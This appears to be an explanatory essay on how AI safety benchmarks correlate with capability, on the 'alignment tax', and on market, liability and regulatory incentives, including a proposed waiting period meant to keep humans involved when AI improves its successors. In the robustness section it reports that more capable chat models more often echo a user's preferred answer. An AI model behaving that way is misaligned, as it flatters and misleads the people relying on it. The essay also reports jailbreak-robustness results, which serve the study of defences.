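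They then used the Spearman correlation to compare the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety test. The correlation is 100% if the two rankings match, −100% if one is the reverse of the other, and near zero if they are unrelated. The table shows the results for robustness.

| Test | What the model faces | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Unaltered photographs that classifiers find hard | 97.9% |
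| ANLI | Questions written to fool older language models | 81.5% |
| AdvGLUE | Questions with typos, rewordings and distractions | 65.5% |
| AdvGLUE++ | Questions altered by stronger attacks | 45.8% |
| GCG | Jailbreaks found by automated search | −28.4% |
| Human jailbreaks | Jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
| PGD | Small pixel changes calculated to fool a classifier | −41.8% |
| TAP | Jailbreaks written by another language model | −42.8% |

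Around half of all the safety tests studied tracked capability closely. Pairs of ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5%, so by this measure ANLI looks like another capability test. Its questions don't change for new models, and they were hard mainly for models that are now obsolete. AdvGLUE's alterations also made little difference, since the tasks it draws on already had a 61.7% correlation with capability.

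Robustness to jailbreaks did not improve with capability, and may have got slightly worse. With only 26 models, a correlation weaker than about 39% in either direction could easily be due to chance, and two of the three jailbreak correlations are that weak. The jailbreaks also came from an existing collection, so they show little about attacks designed for each model. The PGD result is firmer because it covers 63 adversarially trained classifiers. The more accurate classifiers tended to be less robust, as one would expect if their designers had chosen different points along a trade-off curve.

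Some safety scores clearly fell as capability rose. More capable chat models were more likely to repeat the user's preferred answer (−66.8%) and knew more that could help someone make weapons (−81% to −88%). The weapons result is almost true by definition, because the test measures knowledge, but it supports Ren and colleagues' warning that better scores on many safety tests need not mean less risk overall.

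These chat models date from 2024 or earlier. In FAR.AI's July 2026 tests, some leading models resisted attack far better than others, which fits the same pattern.

### What a correlation leaves open

Even a perfect correlation between capability and safety wouldn't show that making a model safer no longer reduces its performance. Suppose a developer releases three generations of a model and makes a version of each with extra safety training.

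| Generation | Task score, ordinary | Safety, ordinary | Task score, extra training | Safety, extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 60 | 47 | 70 |
| 2 | 60 | 70 | 55 | 80 |
| 3 | 70 | 80 | 63 | 90 |

Among the ordinary versions, safety rises with the task score, with a correlation of 100%. The trade-off became steeper even as the models became safer and more capable. Gaining ten points of safety lowered the task score by 3 points in the first generation and by 7 in the third.

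Measuring the trade-off requires comparing the same model with and without a precaution, then repeating the comparison at different levels of capability. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) did this for models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The precaution was a 4,600-word prompt made up of 14 invented conversations with a well-behaved assistant. The prompt typically made small models worse at tasks such as programming, perhaps by confusing them. Larger models did about as well with it as without it.

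This is direct evidence that the performance lost to one precaution shrinks as models grow. But the precaution was a mild prompt with no examples of refusing a dangerous request, so the finding may not extend to safety training that lowers reasoning scores. The gap in clean accuracy that Bunzel measured on ImageNet has also shrunk, although better training methods may explain much of that.

### Judging safety research by what it adds

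If capability alone raises many safety scores, a higher score is not enough to show that safety research has achieved anything. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) proposes judging the research by whether it improves safety relative to capability. Researchers would report a method's effect on both a safety measure, such as robust accuracy, and general capability, such as ordinary ImageNet accuracy.

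Hendrycks and Mazeika compare two ways of improving on a model A. Model B is safer than A and equally capable, while model C is both safer and more capable. B is the clearer improvement, because extra capability can make a model either less accident-prone or more dangerous. They call the added capability a "capabilities externality". Their example is training a model on users' preferences, which tends to make it more capable because users prefer smarter models.

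They also speak loosely of a "safety-capabilities ratio", which would be a poor measure if taken literally. If a model scores 40 for safety and 50 for capability, its ratio is 0.8. Halving its capability score without changing its safety score doubles the ratio to 1.6, though the model is no safer. A better test is whether a method makes a model safer than other models of the same capability.

Hendrycks and Mazeika answer several objections:

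- Some researchers say they need more capable models to study long-term problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that plenty of neglected problems don't require them, and that other people will build such models anyway.
- A well-intentioned company might want to build powerful AI before its rivals do. They doubt that it could keep a large lead, or that racing would reduce risk more than spending the same resources on safety.
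- Safety research might create false confidence and lead to earlier releases. They accept that the field should guard against this.

Developers are most likely to adopt safety methods that also improve performance, so a strict preference for model B over model C could steer researchers away from measures that would spread without any pressure. It makes sense to ask whether a method would also improve the best ordinary models. One that only restores performance lost to an earlier safety measure weakens the trade-off between safety and performance without advancing capability in general.

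Ren and colleagues, including Hendrycks, go further and recommend safety tests where capability alone can't raise the score. A rule that methods be compared on the same model would also solve the problem, but they note that researchers have often abandoned such rules once a test became popular.

### The parts of the alignment tax

*Distinguishing three alignment taxes* divides the alignment tax, the whole extra cost of a safe system over an unsafe one, into

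- lower performance
- development costs, such as researchers' time, computing power and payments to human raters
- delay between initial training and release

One can express lost performance as a tax, which is the extra computing power needed to make up for it. If the safer model has to write two answers and pick the better one to match the unsafe model, the tax is 100%. The essay puts the tax at 40% for a model that has to write four answers on a tenth of its tasks, but the correct figure is 30%, because each of those tasks would have needed one answer anyway.

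The essay's author guesses that developing InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, cost roughly 5% to 20% as much as developing GPT-3, the model it started from. InstructGPT took about nine months to develop, and later models took about three because OpenAI could reuse data and code.

Alignment training can also improve performance. On average, people preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which had not been trained to be helpful. That comparison did not measure any performance lost to refusals and other content restrictions.

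*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) warns that developers may not adopt techniques with a high alignment tax. OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, for example, launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, which became more widely used. The products differed in other ways, so the safeguards may not have been the reason.

### Why two developers might both skip a precaution

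Suppose developers A and B share a market worth $100 million a year in profit. A precaution lowers a model's task score by 3 points, and a developer loses customers worth $5 million to its rival for each point its model trails. A developer that takes the precaution alone therefore loses $15 million. Each developer that skips it also causes accidents that damage trust in the industry, which costs A and B $10 million each.

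| | B takes the precaution | B skips it |
|---|---|---|
| A takes the precaution | A earns 50, B earns 50 | A earns 25, B earns 55 |
| A skips it | A earns 55, B earns 25 | A earns 30, B earns 30 |

A earns $5 million more by skipping the precaution, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore skip it and earn $30 million each, although they would earn $50 million each if both took it. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

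Whether developers take the precaution depends heavily on how much it reduces performance. If it reduced performance by only 1 point, skipping it would win a developer $5 million in customers and lose it $10 million in trust, so both developers would take the precaution without any agreement. The threshold is 2 points, so a modest technical improvement that brought the loss below that could change what the whole industry does.

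### Who could change the outcome

The philanthropic discussion site EA Forum attributes two approaches to the AI researcher Paul Christiano: reducing the tax and finding ways to get developers to pay it.

Buyers could make it unprofitable to skip the precaution by preferring safer products. This would happen if their preference reduced the cost of lost customers from $15 million to $8 million. But buyers would have to know which developer takes the precaution, and they may not care about harm to strangers.

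Liability makes a developer pay for harm to others. Suppose each model without the precaution causes $20 million of harm a year to outsiders. A developer who had to pay all of it would earn $15 million less by skipping the precaution than by taking it. An expected payment of just over $5 million would be enough to make the precaution more profitable than skipping it. The developer might expect to pay less than that if victims can't trace the harm to a particular model, or if the damage is so large that the company would go bankrupt before paying in full.

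David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has argued that AI companies don't need an approval process because product liability and market pressure already discipline them. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, notes that from 9 December 2026 the European Union treats standalone software as a product under strict liability, so victims don't have to prove carelessness. Dario Amodei, who led the 2016 paper on accidents and now runs Anthropic, wants both fault-based liability and regulation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that liability is vital but says it isn't enough on its own.

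A law requiring the precaution would let both developers earn $50 million, minus the cost of compliance. If compliance cost $5 million, a large developer could afford it, but a start-up earning $4 million could not. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Sacks makes this objection to Amodei's proposals, calling them "regulatory capture". They add that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially ones that people can download and modify.

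The developers could instead agree to take the precaution, but each would still gain $5 million by breaking the agreement. Such an agreement between competitors may also violate antitrust law. Sacks told the companies to slow down if they wished, but to stop asking for an antitrust exemption that would let them "form a cartel". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race when it proposed slowing down.

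Amodei thinks competition can also favour safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. In the example, the precaution would pay for itself if it attracted engineers worth more than $5 million a year. Mowshowitz objects that a company trying to lead the field to set a good example also pushes its rivals to build more powerful AI sooner.

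### A cost paid in time

In a November 2026 essay, Amodei proposes a safety measure whose downside is almost entirely delay. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a government agency could extend the wait. The aim is to prevent AI systems from building their own successors without human involvement. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

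Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that such a wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days. The wait applies to each new model in turn, but research continues during each wait with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months.

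Both estimates rely on forecasting models from the AI Futures Project, the group Lifland writes for, so their rough agreement is only weak evidence that they are right. Lifland stresses that both estimates are very uncertain. Still, they fall well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

Anthropic has committed to a 14-day wait as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls this wholly inadequate. If Claude took six more generations to reach a dangerous level, as he supposes, the waits would total only 84 days even if all other research stopped. Gould and Bostock put the actual delay at 37 days. Anthropic also postponed the initial training of its next model by six weeks, but Lifland estimates that this would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days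 because other research continued.

In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, the blogger annawang (2026) suggests starting the waiting period before internal deployment when a developer files a digital fingerprint of the model with an auditor. During this period, the developer could test the model and continue training it, but not use it for other work. A rule that also stopped training would give developers a reason to submit fewer versions for testing.

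A wait also hurts people outside the companies, since it postpones whatever good the models would do. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Sacks's complaint about fixed costs seems less relevant to the wait than to mandatory audits, because the wait would apply only to the most capable new models, not to a start-up's small custom one.

Anthropic's voluntary wait makes it the developer that takes a precaution alone. Amodei therefore wants a legal requirement, but a US law would leave the same problem between countries, which have no common court to enforce an agreement. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the US lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as the US could without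 losing its lead.
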